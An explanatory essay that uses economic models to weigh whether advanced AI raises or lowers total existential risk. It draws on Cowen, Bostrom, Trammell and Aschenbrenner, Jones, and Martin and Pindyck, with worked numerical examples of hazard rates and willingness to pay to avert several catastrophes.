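# Multiple catastrophes and whether AI raises or lowers net existential risk

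## The question and the quantities needed to answer it

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity, or an equally complete and permanent loss of its prospects. Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could perhaps cause one. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might also cause one, if people build systems more capable than themselves and then lose control of them. AI might also change the chance of the other catastrophes, since the same research tools can speed up the design of both vaccines and pathogens. Net existential risk is the probability of existential catastrophe from all causes combined. To judge whether AI raises or lowers it, we compare that probability under a given course of AI development with the probability under a stated alternative.

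The economist Tyler Cowen thinks AI is more likely to lower net existential risk than to raise it. One reply is that AI may raise other existential risks before it lowers them.

Cowen (2023), in *Sam Altman's Ouster and the AI Safety Debate*, a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives reprinted, argued that humanity already faces many existential risks and needs better science to limit them, and that strong AI is one way to improve science. He granted that nobody has a scientific way of measuring whether AI raises or lowers total risk, so his claim is a judgment about a general tendency. The view is fairly common. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, attributes to five speakers the argument that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would solve humanity's existential threats.

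People who do not want AI stopped also make this reply. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that people now alive have a longer life expectancy if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. But he also thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time superintelligence becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall, for example because of new bioweapons or a major war. The review *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) lists similar routes to disaster and notes a lack of probabilistic estimates for them.

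Both claims could be true, since AI might raise the other risks for ten years and then lower them for the next thousand. Whether Cowen and his critics disagree depends on what they are comparing and over what period.

### Three comparisons

Someone who asks whether AI raises or lowers risk may be comparing AI with no AI ever, AI sooner with AI later, or faster with slower technological progress in general.

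Bostrom compares the choice between developing AI and never developing it to that of a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. Refusing the operation is also risky, so he describes the choice as one between "different risky trajectories". Cowen likewise calls the default path without AI "hardly comforting". But in the same column he says that nobody is going to stop AI, and in a later essay for *The Free Press* he answered "Not much" when a friend asked what could stop it or significantly slow it. If he is right, a world without AI is not an available option, and showing that AI is better than no AI is of limited use, because it leaves open whether careful development is better than hasty development.

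In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) considers whether to deploy superintelligence sooner or later. In the model, superintelligence could defend humanity against bioweapons and nuclear weapons, so each year of delay leaves humanity without that defence but gives people more time to make the system safer. Most of AI's protective benefit does not affect the choice, because AI arrives either way and delay loses only the protection it would have provided in the meantime. A person can therefore believe that AI will eventually reduce existential risk greatly and still consistently want it to come later.

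Growth economics compares faster and slower technological progress in general. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) ask what happens to risk under a sector-neutral acceleration, in which all technology, protective and dangerous, speeds up in equal proportion. AI might produce something like that if it sped up every kind of research. They warn that their basic result does not cover faster progress in AI alone, with vaccines and arms control moving at their old pace.

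Much public argument makes none of these comparisons. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers uses "x-risk" to mean the risk of extinction from AI and sets other causes aside. It is sensible to ask how large that risk is, but the answer is only one input to net risk.

### Hazard rates and the time horizon

The hazard rate (h) is the probability per year of an existential catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over time, and the probability of survival is e^(−cumulative risk). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses months instead of years. In its example, a hazard rate of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative risk of 0.12. The probability of survival is then e^(−0.12), or about 89%, and the probability of catastrophe is about 11%. Cumulative risk can exceed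 1 because it is not itself a probability. For example, a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 1.39.

If the annual risk of existential catastrophe stays constant, however small it is, humanity has no chance of surviving forever. At 0.1% a year, it has a 90% chance of lasting a century, 37% of lasting a thousand years and about 0.005% of lasting ten thousand. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that long-run survival is possible only if the sum of the annual risks over all future time is finite, which requires the world to eventually become safer and safer. Permanently halting technological development once dangerous technology exists would not meet this condition, because the annual risk would stop falling.

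So the horizon matters, and so does the alternative. Suppose, with numbers invented for the purpose, that the background risk (the risk from everything except AI) is 0.1% a year. Introducing AI now carries a single 6% chance of catastrophe. Introducing it in ten years carries 3%, because people use the time to make it safer. Once AI is safely in place, a residual risk of 0.01% a year remains. The probability of catastrophe is then:

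| Course | Within 20 years | Within 100 years | Within 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI never | 2.0% | 9.5% | 39.3% |
| AI now | 6.2% | 6.9% | 10.6% |
| AI in ten years | 4.1% | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Does AI now raise or lower net existential risk? Against no AI ever, it raises the risk over 20 years and lowers it over 100, with the change of sign at about year 69. Against AI in ten years, it raises the risk at all three horizons. Nobody in this example disagrees about a single fact. "Net risk" simply has no value until someone names the alternative and the horizon. (The 6% comes with a change and the 0.1% builds up with time, a difference that governs most questions of timing.)

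### How separate risks combine

Suppose humanity faces two independent risks over the same century, each of 10%. The probability of escaping both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the total risk is 19%. Adding the two risks would give 20%, because it counts twice the 1% of cases in which either catastrophe alone would have been enough.

Removing one of the two risks therefore lowers the total by 9 percentage points, from 19% to 10%. The larger the other risk, the smaller this reduction. If the other risk were 90%, the total would be 91%, and removing the 10% risk would lower it by only one point. Cumulative hazards, however, add exactly. Each 10% risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.105, the sum is 0.211, and e^(−0.211) gives the same 0.81 probability of survival. This is why the models in this field mostly work with hazard rates. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) includes a well-known discussion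 of how such risks combine. *A critique of The Precipice* doubts Ord's probability estimates but finds his mathematics of combination very solid.

The rule assumes that the catastrophes are equally bad, so that only their probabilities matter, and that they are independent. The reference entry *Total existential risk* states the first assumption and defends it as typically warranted. The second matters because the two 10% risks would give a total of 10% if they always struck in the same circumstances and 20% if they never did. Independence is harder to assume with AI, since a pandemic that someone designed with its help belongs under both AI and pandemics. Anyone adding up a list of risks has to choose one heading for it to avoid counting it twice.

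### The static break-even

The combination rule gives a simple test of Cowen's claim. Let q be the probability of catastrophe from all other causes over some fixed horizon, if there is no AI. Let AI bring a risk p of its own, and change the other risks from q to q'. Without AI, humanity survives with probability 1 − q. With AI, it survives with probability (1 − p)(1 − q'). Total risk falls only when

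(1 − p)(1 − q') > 1 − q,

and solving for p gives

p < (q − q') / (1 − q').

With q = 10% and q' = 5%, the limit is 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%. This is slightly more than the 5 percentage points by which AI reduces the other risks, because some of the worlds AI would destroy would have perished anyway.

If AI eliminated every other danger, q' would be zero and the limit would be q itself, so AI can never be worth a risk of its own greater than the whole risk it replaces. The tolerable AI risk therefore depends heavily on the background risk, and two people who agree entirely about AI could set very different limits. If AI halves the other risks, someone who puts them at 1% should tolerate an AI risk of only 0.5%, while someone who puts them at 30% can tolerate 17.6%.

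The case for AI as a protector has to rest on human-made dangers, because natural risks are too small for AI to reduce the total much by removing them. Cowen's column opens with supervolcanoes and stray asteroids alongside nuclear war. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that humanity's natural hazard rate is below 1 in 870,000 a year, or less than about 1 in 8,700 over a century. An AI that eliminated natural risk and did nothing else would lower total risk only if the risk it introduced were smaller than that.

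The reply to Cowen fits the same formula. If AI makes the other risks worse, q' exceeds q, the limit is negative, and even an AI that could never itself go wrong raises total risk. But the reply is about the order of events, and the formula doesn't include time. Since q' might be above q over ten years but below it over a century, the test has to be run separately for each time horizon.

When p and q' are uncertain, averaging them separately can misstate the total risk, because an AI powerful enough to suppress pandemics and wars is presumably also powerful enough to be dangerous. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) similarly remarks that the worlds where AI's economic benefits are largest seem the most likely to pose existential risk. Suppose q is 10%, and AI is equally likely to be strong, with p = 8% and q' = 2%, or weak, with p = 0 and q' = 10%. Using the average values, p = 4% and q' =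 6%, gives a total risk of 9.76%. Calculating the total risk in each case and then averaging gives 9.92%, so two-thirds of the apparent reduction from 10% was an error caused by averaging p and q' first.

### Probability and welfare

Whether a policy lowers the probability of catastrophe and whether it makes people better off are separate questions. In the simplest model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence brought everyone's death rate down to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately then increases life expectancy whenever the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. Even at a 50% chance, life expectancy rises from 40 years to 700. The paper's richer models often favour some delay, but they too measure the welfare of existing people. In a note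 on the forum version, Bostrom says that he set aside a planned analysis of how to minimize existential risk.

Measuring outcomes by welfare requires two more quantities. The discount rate (ρ) is the yearly rate at which a planner marks down future welfare because it comes later. At 3%, Bostrom's middle value, a year of life fifty years from now counts for 22% as much as a year today. Relative risk aversion (η) describes how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of a further dollar if η = 1 and cuts it to a quarter if η = 2. When η is above 1, utility has an upper limit, so even infinite wealth can justify only a limited chance of death.

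In Jones's simple model, how long society should run the AI depends heavily on η. Each year the AI runs, it raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction, a figure he calls "completely made up". With η = 1, society does best to run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With η = 2, it should stop after about four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the accumulated risk is 4%. In both cases, the choice that maximizes expected welfare raises the probability of catastrophe. Banning the AI would remove that risk but lower expected welfare.

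This model assumes that doing without AI is perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object to this assumption in the 2025 version of their paper, because standing still has its own risks if any risky technology already exists. Houlden (2024), in a summary of *The AI Dilemma* for non-economists, suggests addressing this by reading ρ as the annual existential risk from sources other than AI. This adds background risk to the equations, but ρ cancels out of Jones's simplest decision because running the AI doesn't change it. The model still omits AI's second role, as a means of preventing other catastrophes.

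Welfare and probability give the same ranking only under special assumptions. Binder makes one such assumption, that humanity's long-term success is so valuable that nothing before it matters by comparison. Economists who ask what society would pay to avert a catastrophe do not assume this. The next two sections follow their work and concern welfare. The later sections mainly concern probability, which is what Cowen's claim is about.

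## What averting one catastrophe is worth when several threaten consumption

If two risks could each end humanity, removing one achieves less the larger the other is. But most of the catastrophes that governments prepare for would leave people alive and poorer. Society should usually be willing to pay more to eliminate one of these when the remaining threats are worse. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) explains why, and shows that this complicates the choice of which catastrophes to avert. A society might face five, each worth more to avert than averting it would cost, and still do best to avert only three.

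Martin and Pindyck measure the value of averting a catastrophe by willingness to pay (w), the largest share of consumption that society would permanently give up to avert it. They express cost in the same units, as the permanent tax on consumption (τ) that would just pay for prevention. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis evaluates each project separately and approves it if w exceeds τ. This works for a dam, which hardly changes a country's total consumption. But preventing pandemics or nuclear terrorism might take several per cent of total consumption, and people who have already given up that much will feel the next sacrifice more. Economists have known since at least the 1970s that large projects affect one another's value in this way. Martin and Pindyck add a rule for choosing among them.

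### Two catastrophes that each halve consumption

Their simplest example has two periods. Consumption today is 1. At a later date two catastrophes will certainly strike unless society averts them, and each halves consumption. Prevention takes a share of consumption in both periods. There is no discounting, and η = 2, so consumption C gives utility −1/C. (The minus sign is harmless, since only comparisons matter.)

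If society does nothing, later consumption is a quarter of today's, and total utility is −1 − 4 = −5. If one catastrophe disappeared at no cost, the total would be −1 − 2 = −3. Giving up a share w of consumption in both periods divides these utilities by 1 − w, so the largest share society would give up to avert one catastrophe solves −3/(1 − w) = −5, which gives w = 0.40. The largest share it would give up to avert both solves −2/(1 − w) = −5, which gives w = 0.60. If there were only one catastrophe to begin with, the largest share it would give up to avert it would solve −2/(1 − w) = −3, which gives w = 0.33.

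So the threat of a second catastrophe raises the value of averting the first from 33% of consumption to 40%, but averting both is worth 60%, well below twice 40%.

Suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Either project alone passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, since its 40% benefit exceeds its 35% cost. Doing nothing gives −5, averting one gives −3/0.65 = −4.62, and averting both gives −2/0.65² = −4.73. Society does best to avert exactly one, and it doesn't matter which. After society averts one, averting the other is worth only a third of remaining consumption, which is less than the 35% it costs.

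Background risk has two opposing effects on the value of averting a catastrophe. If one catastrophe has already cut consumption from 1 to 0.5, another that halves it again destroys 0.25 units instead of 0.5. But each unit matters more to poorer people, and at η = 2 this effect is larger. Falling from 1 to 0.5 lowers utility by one unit, while falling from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers it by two. In general, the utility lost when a given fraction of consumption disappears is proportional to C^(1−η), where C is consumption before the loss. The two effects cancel at η = 1, and below 1 background risk makes averting a catastrophe less valuable.

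Whether η exceeds 1 is an unsettled empirical question. Martin and Pindyck cite values of 2 to 5 or higher from finance and macroeconomics. In *Relative Risk Aversion*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025) collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies and concluded that published figures are too high because of publication bias. After correcting for this bias, they put the mean at 1 in economics and at 2 to 7 in finance. If the economics figure is right, little of what follows will probably matter in practice. Martin and Pindyck regard η as partly a choice for policymakers, because it also reflects how much policymakers dislike inequality between generations.

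### Catastrophes that keep arriving

In the full model, catastrophes strike at random and can recur. Consumption grows at a steady rate g. Catastrophes of type i arrive independently of the other types, at an average rate of λᵢ a year. Each one permanently multiplies consumption by a random fraction z, and growth then resumes from the lower level. Martin and Pindyck think it makes sense to model pandemics, nuclear terrorism and nuclear war as recurring, though perhaps not a climate catastrophe. They cover catastrophes that can happen only once in an appendix.

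Utility is C^(1−η)/(1−η), which is negative when η is above 1 and moves towards zero as people get richer. Growth shrinks its size at the rate (η − 1)g a year, and discounting shrinks it at the rate ρ. Catastrophes enlarge it. Each arrival multiplies utility by z^(1−η), a number above 1, so on average type i makes the negative total grow at the rate

λᵢ′ = λᵢ × (E[z^(1−η)] − 1),

where E means the average over possible losses. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, a follow-up paper, call this the risk- and impact-adjusted arrival rate. It counts how often a catastrophe comes and weights each arrival by the damage to utility. Let D stand for the net rate at which expected future utility shrinks:

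D = ρ + (η − 1)g − (λ₁′ + λ₂′ + …).

Adding up utility over all future time then gives a welfare of −1/[(η − 1)D], which is finite only if D is positive.

Willingness to pay follows in two steps. Averting catastrophe i takes λᵢ′ out of the sum, so D rises to D + λᵢ′. Giving up a share w of consumption multiplies utility by (1 − w)^(1−η). Society is indifferent when the two changes offset each other:

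(1 − wᵢ)^(1−η) = (D + λᵢ′)/D = 1 + λᵢ′/D.

Background risk enters through D. The more other catastrophes threaten, the smaller D is, and the more any single one is worth averting.

### Benefits add, costs multiply

Define the benefit of averting catastrophe i, in terms of utility, as Bᵢ = (1 − wᵢ)^(1−η) − 1. By the equation above, this is simply λᵢ′/D. The benefit of averting several catastrophes is therefore the sum of their separate benefits. Define the cost in the same way, as Kᵢ = (1 − τᵢ)^(1−η) − 1. Costs do not add. Taxes of 20% and 10% leave 0.8 × 0.9 of consumption, so utility is multiplied by (1 + K₁)(1 + K₂). The best set of catastrophes to avert is the one that maximizes

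(1 + sum of the Bs) / (product of the (1 + K)s).

Suppose society will certainly avert catastrophe 1. Averting catastrophe 2 as well raises this ratio only if 1 + B₁ + B₂ exceeds (1 + B₁)(1 + K₂), which simplifies to

B₂/K₂ > 1 + B₁.

An ordinary cost-benefit test would require only that B₂/K₂ exceed 1, but here the hurdle rises with the value of the project society has already adopted. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, η = 3, and averting one catastrophe in isolation is worth 60% of consumption and averting the other is worth 20%. Averting the less serious one would cost 10%. B₁ is 5.25, so the hurdle, 1 + B₁, is 6.25, while B₂/K₂ is only about 2.4. Once the worse catastrophe is averted, averting the other is worth about 4% of remaining consumption, which is less than it costs, so society should not avert it.

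The same problem arises with small catastrophes if there are enough of them. If averting each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, society should avert only 17 of them when η = 2 and only six when η = 4, however many remain. The intuition, given in an earlier version of the paper (Martin and Pindyck, 2014), is that society would have almost nothing left to consume if it paid to avert every one of a very large number of catastrophes.

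A natural way to apply the rule is to choose the single best project first, then the best addition to it, and so on. This can fail. Take η = 2 and three catastrophes. One is worth half of consumption to avert and would cost a third, so B = 1 and K = 0.5. Two lesser ones are each worth 37.5% and would cost 20%, so B = 0.6 and K = 0.25. The ratio to maximize comes out as follows:

| Catastrophes averted | Ratio |
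|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| One lesser | 1.28 |
| The worst | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| The worst and one lesser | 1.39 |
| Both lesser | 1.41 |

The best plan does not avert the worst catastrophe, but a planner who proceeds step by step starts with that one, adds one of the others, and stops because a third project would lower the ratio. Ranking projects by B/K would have worked here, but it fails in another example, where one project has B = 8 and K = 0.4 and a second has B = 36 and K = 4. The first has a much higher benefit-to-cost ratio, yet society should choose only the second. In general, the planner has to compare every possible combination of projects, and with seven catastrophes there are 128.

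None of this applies when η = 1, the case of logarithmic utility. Losing a given fraction of consumption, whether to a catastrophe or to a tax, then reduces utility by the same amount whatever else has happened. Society can therefore consider each catastrophe separately and should avert it whenever w exceeds τ. But if η is high enough, society should avert exactly one catastrophe.

The results also depend on measuring costs as a share of the level of consumption. A referee pointed out that if both costs and benefits changed the growth rate instead, the ordinary test would work again. Martin and Pindyck reply that using levels is conventional and more reasonable. That seems right for a vaccine factory or for inspecting shipping containers, which take a share of each year's output. It seems less obviously right for restrictions on research, whose main cost might be slower growth.

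### Seven catastrophes with rough numbers

To show how the rule might work in practice, Martin and Pindyck estimated the arrival rate, average damage and cost of prevention for seven catastrophes. They describe damage with an impact parameter β. When a catastrophe occurs, it destroys on average a fraction 1/(β + 1) of consumption, so a low β means a severe catastrophe. They set both ρ and g at 2% a year.

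| Catastrophe | Arrivals per year | β | Average loss | Cost | w, η = 2 | w, η = 4 | Avert at η = 2? | Avert at η = 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 0.02 | 5 | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% | Yes | Yes |
| Climate | 0.004 | 4 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% | No | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 17 | 6% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% | Yes | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 32 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% | Yes | No |
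| Floods | 0.17 | 100 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% | Yes | Yes |
| Storms | 0.14 | 100 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% | Yes | No |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 100 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% | No | No |

Averting each of the seven catastrophes passes the ordinary test at both values of η, but society should avert only five of them at η = 2 and only four at η = 4. The amounts society would pay to avert each one separately add up to 46% of consumption at η = 2 and 91% at η = 4, but it would pay only 34% and 44%, respectively, to avert all seven together.

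Background risk accounts for a good part of these figures. If a mega-virus were the only threat, the same formula would give a willingness to pay of 12.5% at η = 2 and 14.5% at η = 4. The other six catastrophes raise these to 15.9% and 30.9%. In their follow-up on pandemics that kill, Martin and Pindyck similarly attribute about 40% of the willingness to pay to avert them to the background threat of economic contractions, with η = 3.

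Climate and bioterrorism change places as η rises. At η = 2, averting either is worth a little under 5% of consumption. At η = 4 climate is worth 18% and bioterrorism 8%. With the loss distribution that Martin and Pindyck use, each arrival has a weight of

(η − 1)/(β + 1 − η)

in the adjusted arrival rate. For climate, where β is 4, raising η from 2 to 4 increases this weight from 1/3 to 3. For bioterrorism, where β is 32, it goes from 1/31 to 3/29, only about a threefold rise. High risk aversion puts most of the weight on catastrophes that might take a very large share of consumption, even if they seldom come.

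The authors stress that these numbers are rough. Floods, storms and earthquakes have decades of data behind them. For nuclear terrorism, they averaged two forecasts of the chance of an attack on the United States within ten years, about 50% and about 5%. The higher forecast dates from 2004, and the decade passed without an attack. They assumed that bioterrorism is about as likely as nuclear terrorism. They knew of no estimate of the cost of preventing a mega-virus, so their 2% is a best guess. They left out nuclear war, asteroids and a few other dangers.

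Some of the answers are also very sensitive to the inputs. At η = 4, the four catastrophes worth averting raise the hurdle for any further project to about 4.8, and storms just miss it with a ratio of 4.7. If protecting buildings from storms cost slightly less, storms would be worth averting too. The case for averting mega-viruses is much more robust, since at both values of η averting them is worth far more than averting anything else in the table and costs no more than most.

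### AI as one project that acts on several catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck extend the model in ways that allow it to be applied to AI. A policy can reduce a catastrophe's arrival rate without eliminating it, and halving the rate delivers exactly half of B. A single policy can also act on several catastrophes, as when better intelligence work reduces both nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism, and its benefit is then the sum of its effects on each. Martin and Pindyck do not consider a policy that creates a new catastrophe, but the same arithmetic covers it, because the new catastrophe's adjusted arrival rate counts against the policy.

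The following illustration calculates how often an AI catastrophe could strike before AI did more harm than good. It combines their figures for existing catastrophes with figures for AI invented for this report. Suppose that AI halves the arrival rates of mega-viruses, nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism through better vaccines, surveillance and intelligence. Suppose it also introduces a catastrophe that destroys 20% of consumption on average (β = 4) and can happen repeatedly. Repetition is a reasonable assumption for AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI poses several independent catastrophic risks, which could materialize at different stages of its development, including long after AI reaches general human-level abilities.

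| Catastrophe | Arrivals per year | Weight, η = 2 | Weight, η = 4 | Adjusted rate, η = 2 | Adjusted rate, η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 0.02 | 1/4 | 3/2 | 0.50% | 3.00% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 1/16 | 3/14 | 0.25% | 0.86% |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 1/31 | 3/29 | 0.13% | 0.41% |
| Sum | | | | 0.88% | 4.27% |
| Half the sum, which AI removes | | | | 0.44% | 2.14% |

The new catastrophe has a weight of 1/3 at η = 2 and 3 at η = 4. AI therefore breaks even when

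λ × 1/3 = 0.44%, or λ = 1.3% a year, at η = 2, and
λ × 3 = 2.14%, or λ = 0.7% a year, at η = 4.

These rates correspond to one AI catastrophe every 76 years and one every 140 years. They leave out the cost of developing AI and any effect on economic growth.

More risk-averse people gain more from AI's protection, since the amount that AI removes from the adjusted rates is nearly five times as large at η = 4. But the weight of the new catastrophe is nine times as large, so the tolerable arrival rate falls by almost half. Higher risk aversion gives more weight to rare, enormous losses, which is also why climate moved up the ranking. AI's benefits in this illustration come partly from reducing terrorist attacks, which do moderate damage, while the catastrophe it introduces has a small chance of being enormous. About one in 16 arrivals of that catastrophe (β = 4) destroys more than half of consumption,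 compared with fewer than one in 100,000 for nuclear terrorism (β = 17). If AI's own catastrophe were typically mild and the ones it prevented were severe, raising η would increase the tolerable arrival rate.

The limit depends heavily on mega-viruses, which provide 57% of the protective benefit at η = 2 and 70% at η = 4. If society had already eliminated them by other means, the limit would fall to about 0.6% a year at η = 2 and 0.2% at η = 4. Some of the protective benefit credited to AI therefore depends on assuming that nobody will otherwise do much about pandemics. If AI doubled the rate of bioterrorism while halving the other two, the limits would be about 0.7% and 0.5%. The discount rate, growth, and catastrophes that AI doesn't affect have no bearing on the limit. They enter through D, which affects how much AI is worth but not whether its value is positive.

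Martin and Pindyck show that the rule for choosing projects also holds for those that might raise consumption, such as blue-sky research. But when η is above 1, utility has an upper limit, so no breakthrough can have a weight above 1, whereas a catastrophe can. A breakthrough that permanently doubles consumption has a weight of 1/2 at η = 2 and 7/8 at η = 4. At η = 2, one doubling more than makes up for one AI catastrophe. At η = 4, it takes between three and four separate doublings, and no single breakthrough would be enough, however large.

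Steady growth can still matter a lot. If AI also permanently raised the growth rate by one percentage point, the tolerable arrival rate would rise from 1.3% to 4.3% a year at η = 2, and from 0.7% to 1.7% at η = 4. In both cases the extra growth is worth more than the protection against all three catastrophes. But this is a gain in welfare, so it has no bearing on Cowen's claim about risk.

### Linked threats, changing rates and extinction

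Martin and Pindyck assume that different types of catastrophe arrive independently. Sepasspour (2023), in *A new "all-hazards" approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats*, traces nuclear, biological and technological threats to common drivers such as geopolitical competition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes common causes that produce several failures at once from failures that spread from one system to another. Martin and Pindyck's model can accommodate some common causes. For example, it can treat an event that damages both health and infrastructure as a further type of catastrophe with a larger loss. But it does not let one catastrophe raise the arrival rate of another, as a war might raise the chance of an engineered pandemic. With η above 1, losses that bunch together do more harm than the same losses spread out, so assuming independence probably understates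 the risk.

Martin and Pindyck also assume that arrival rates stay constant forever once society has decided which catastrophes to avert, though they admit this is doubtful for climate. It is more doubtful for AI, because its dangers may be concentrated in the years when people are still learning to control it, and its protective uses may come later. Tsur and Zemel (2016), in *Coping with multiple catastrophic threats*, let policy change the rates gradually and found that background threats can either raise or lower the best level of effort. In one of their numerical examples, society spends 40% of its income in the long run on reducing one fairly mild threat. When a second threat with ten times the damage parameter is added, society spends 50% on the new threat and 30% on the mild one. This is compatible with Martin and Pindyck's result. A second threat makes the first more worth averting,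 but spending on the second leaves people poorer and makes further sacrifices harder.

The model works less well for severe losses. The weight (η − 1)/(β + 1 − η) grows without limit as η approaches β + 1, so for a catastrophe with β = 4, welfare becomes minus infinity at η = 5, however rarely the catastrophe arrives. The problem can also appear at lower values of η. In the AI illustration with η = 4 and no extra growth, D reaches zero when the new catastrophe arrives at 1.2% a year, a rate that would have been acceptable at η = 2. A small change in η, which economists cannot determine precisely, can therefore make a worthwhile project infinitely bad.

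Extinction does not fit the model. When η is above 1, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero (at η = 2, for example, utility is −1/C). If extinction means zero consumption, any chance of it makes welfare minus infinity. Society should then be willing to give up almost everything to remove that chance, and a policy that leaves a 1% risk of extinction scores the same as one that leaves a 50% risk.

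## How the result changes when a catastrophe would end humanity

Economists usually avoid infinite losses by setting the utility of being dead to zero and adding a constant to the utility of being alive, so that death is a large but finite loss. This change reverses the main result of the consumption model. Each extinction risk is now less worth removing when there are others, and removing one makes the others more worth removing.

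### Two hazards that could each end humanity

Suppose people enjoy a constant utility u every year for as long as humanity survives. Adding up all future years, each discounted at the rate ρ and weighted by the probability e^(−ht) that humanity survives to enjoy it, gives the value of the future:

V = u/(ρ + h).

Extinction risk therefore has the same effect as a higher discount rate. Take ρ = 1% and two independent hazards of 0.2% a year each:

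| Hazards remaining | Value of the future | Gain from removing one more |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 71.4u | 11.9u |
| One | 83.3u | 16.7u |
| Neither | 100u | |

Removing either hazard alone gains 11.9u. Removing both gains 28.6u, which is more than the two separate gains combined (23.8u), because people saved from one hazard can still die from the other.

The largest share x of utility worth giving up for ever to remove a hazard h₁ solves (1 − x)u/(ρ + h − h₁) = u/(ρ + h), which gives

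x = h₁/(ρ + h).

The share falls as other extinction risks rise, because the total hazard h is in the denominator. In the example, the share is 16.7% with one hazard and 14.3% with two. The difference is small because a 1% discount rate already gives the distant future little weight. With a discount rate of ρ = 0.1%, the shares would be 67% and 40%.

Suppose removing each hazard costs 15% of utility. Removing one leaves 0.85 × 83.3u = 70.8u, slightly less than the 71.4u from doing nothing. Removing both leaves 0.85² × 100u = 72.3u, so society should carry out both projects, even though neither passes a cost-benefit test on its own. In the example where two catastrophes each halved consumption, each project passed the test on its own, but society should have carried out only one.

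The results differ because survivors of a consumption catastrophe are poorer and so suffer more from the next loss, whereas extinction leaves nobody for a second catastrophe to hurt.

This reversal applies only to benefits. Costs still come out of consumption, and people who have paid for one project feel the next payment more. Suppose that η = 2 and a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, as Jones assumes for the United States. Removing one of two hazards is then worth 46% of consumption while the other remains, and 50% if the other disappears at no cost. But if removing the other cost more than about 12% of consumption, removing the remaining hazard would be worth less than 46% of what people had left. Actual spending is far below this level, so the effect on benefits outweighs the effect on costs. Martin and Pindyck put the 2018 budget of the US Centers for Disease Control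 and Prevention at about $8 billion, which is less than 0.1% of American consumption.

### When some catastrophes kill and others impoverish

Both kinds of catastrophe fit in one formula. In the consumption model, the benefit of averting catastrophe i was λᵢ′/D, and every other consumption catastrophe made D smaller. An extinction hazard makes it larger, so the benefit becomes

Bᵢ = λᵢ′/(D + h).

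With the earlier figures and η = 2, an extinction hazard of 0.4% a year would lower the willingness to pay to avert a mega-virus from 15.9% of consumption to 14.1%, because there is less reason to protect future incomes if there may be nobody to receive them. Consumption catastrophes also reduce the willingness to pay to prevent extinction, because a poorer future is worth less and poorer people find it harder to pay.

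Martin and Pindyck seem to contradict this in their follow-up paper on pandemics that kill people without making survivors poorer. They found that pandemics and economic disasters each make the other more worth averting. With η = 3 and a pandemic about every 50 years that kills 4% of people on average, society would give up about 10% of consumption to avert pandemics and 23% to avert economic disasters. About an eighth of that 23% comes from the threat of pandemics.

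The result depends on treating a death as equivalent to a very large drop in one person's consumption, about three-quarters at η = 3. The person's wealth then passes to heirs or to the rest of society, so a later economic disaster still reduces the welfare counted on that person's behalf, as if it had struck someone very poor. This makes some sense when a pandemic kills one person in 25, but not when humanity goes extinct, because no heirs remain.

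Martin and Pindyck measure the loss from each death by the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, scaled up to one life. They set it at seven times lifetime consumption. They warn that this values the lives of all Americans at about $3,000 trillion, roughly four times the present value of US output over the next 40 years, and so overstates what society could pay to save very many people at once. Reducing the multiple from seven to three roughly halves the willingness to pay to avert pandemics.

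### What one person would pay when several things could kill them

Economists had already studied a similar problem for individuals, such as whether a serious heart condition makes someone willing to pay more or less to reduce their risk of dying in a car accident.

In *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996) described a "dead-anyway" effect: people who will probably die soon will pay more to reduce their risk, because they give up little by spending money they may not live to use. If money is worthless to the dead, a person with a 50% risk of dying would pay twice as much for a given small reduction in risk as a person with almost no risk. *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002) points out that this reasoning assumes there is no market for annuities or life insurance, which let people move money between the case where they live and the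 one where they die.

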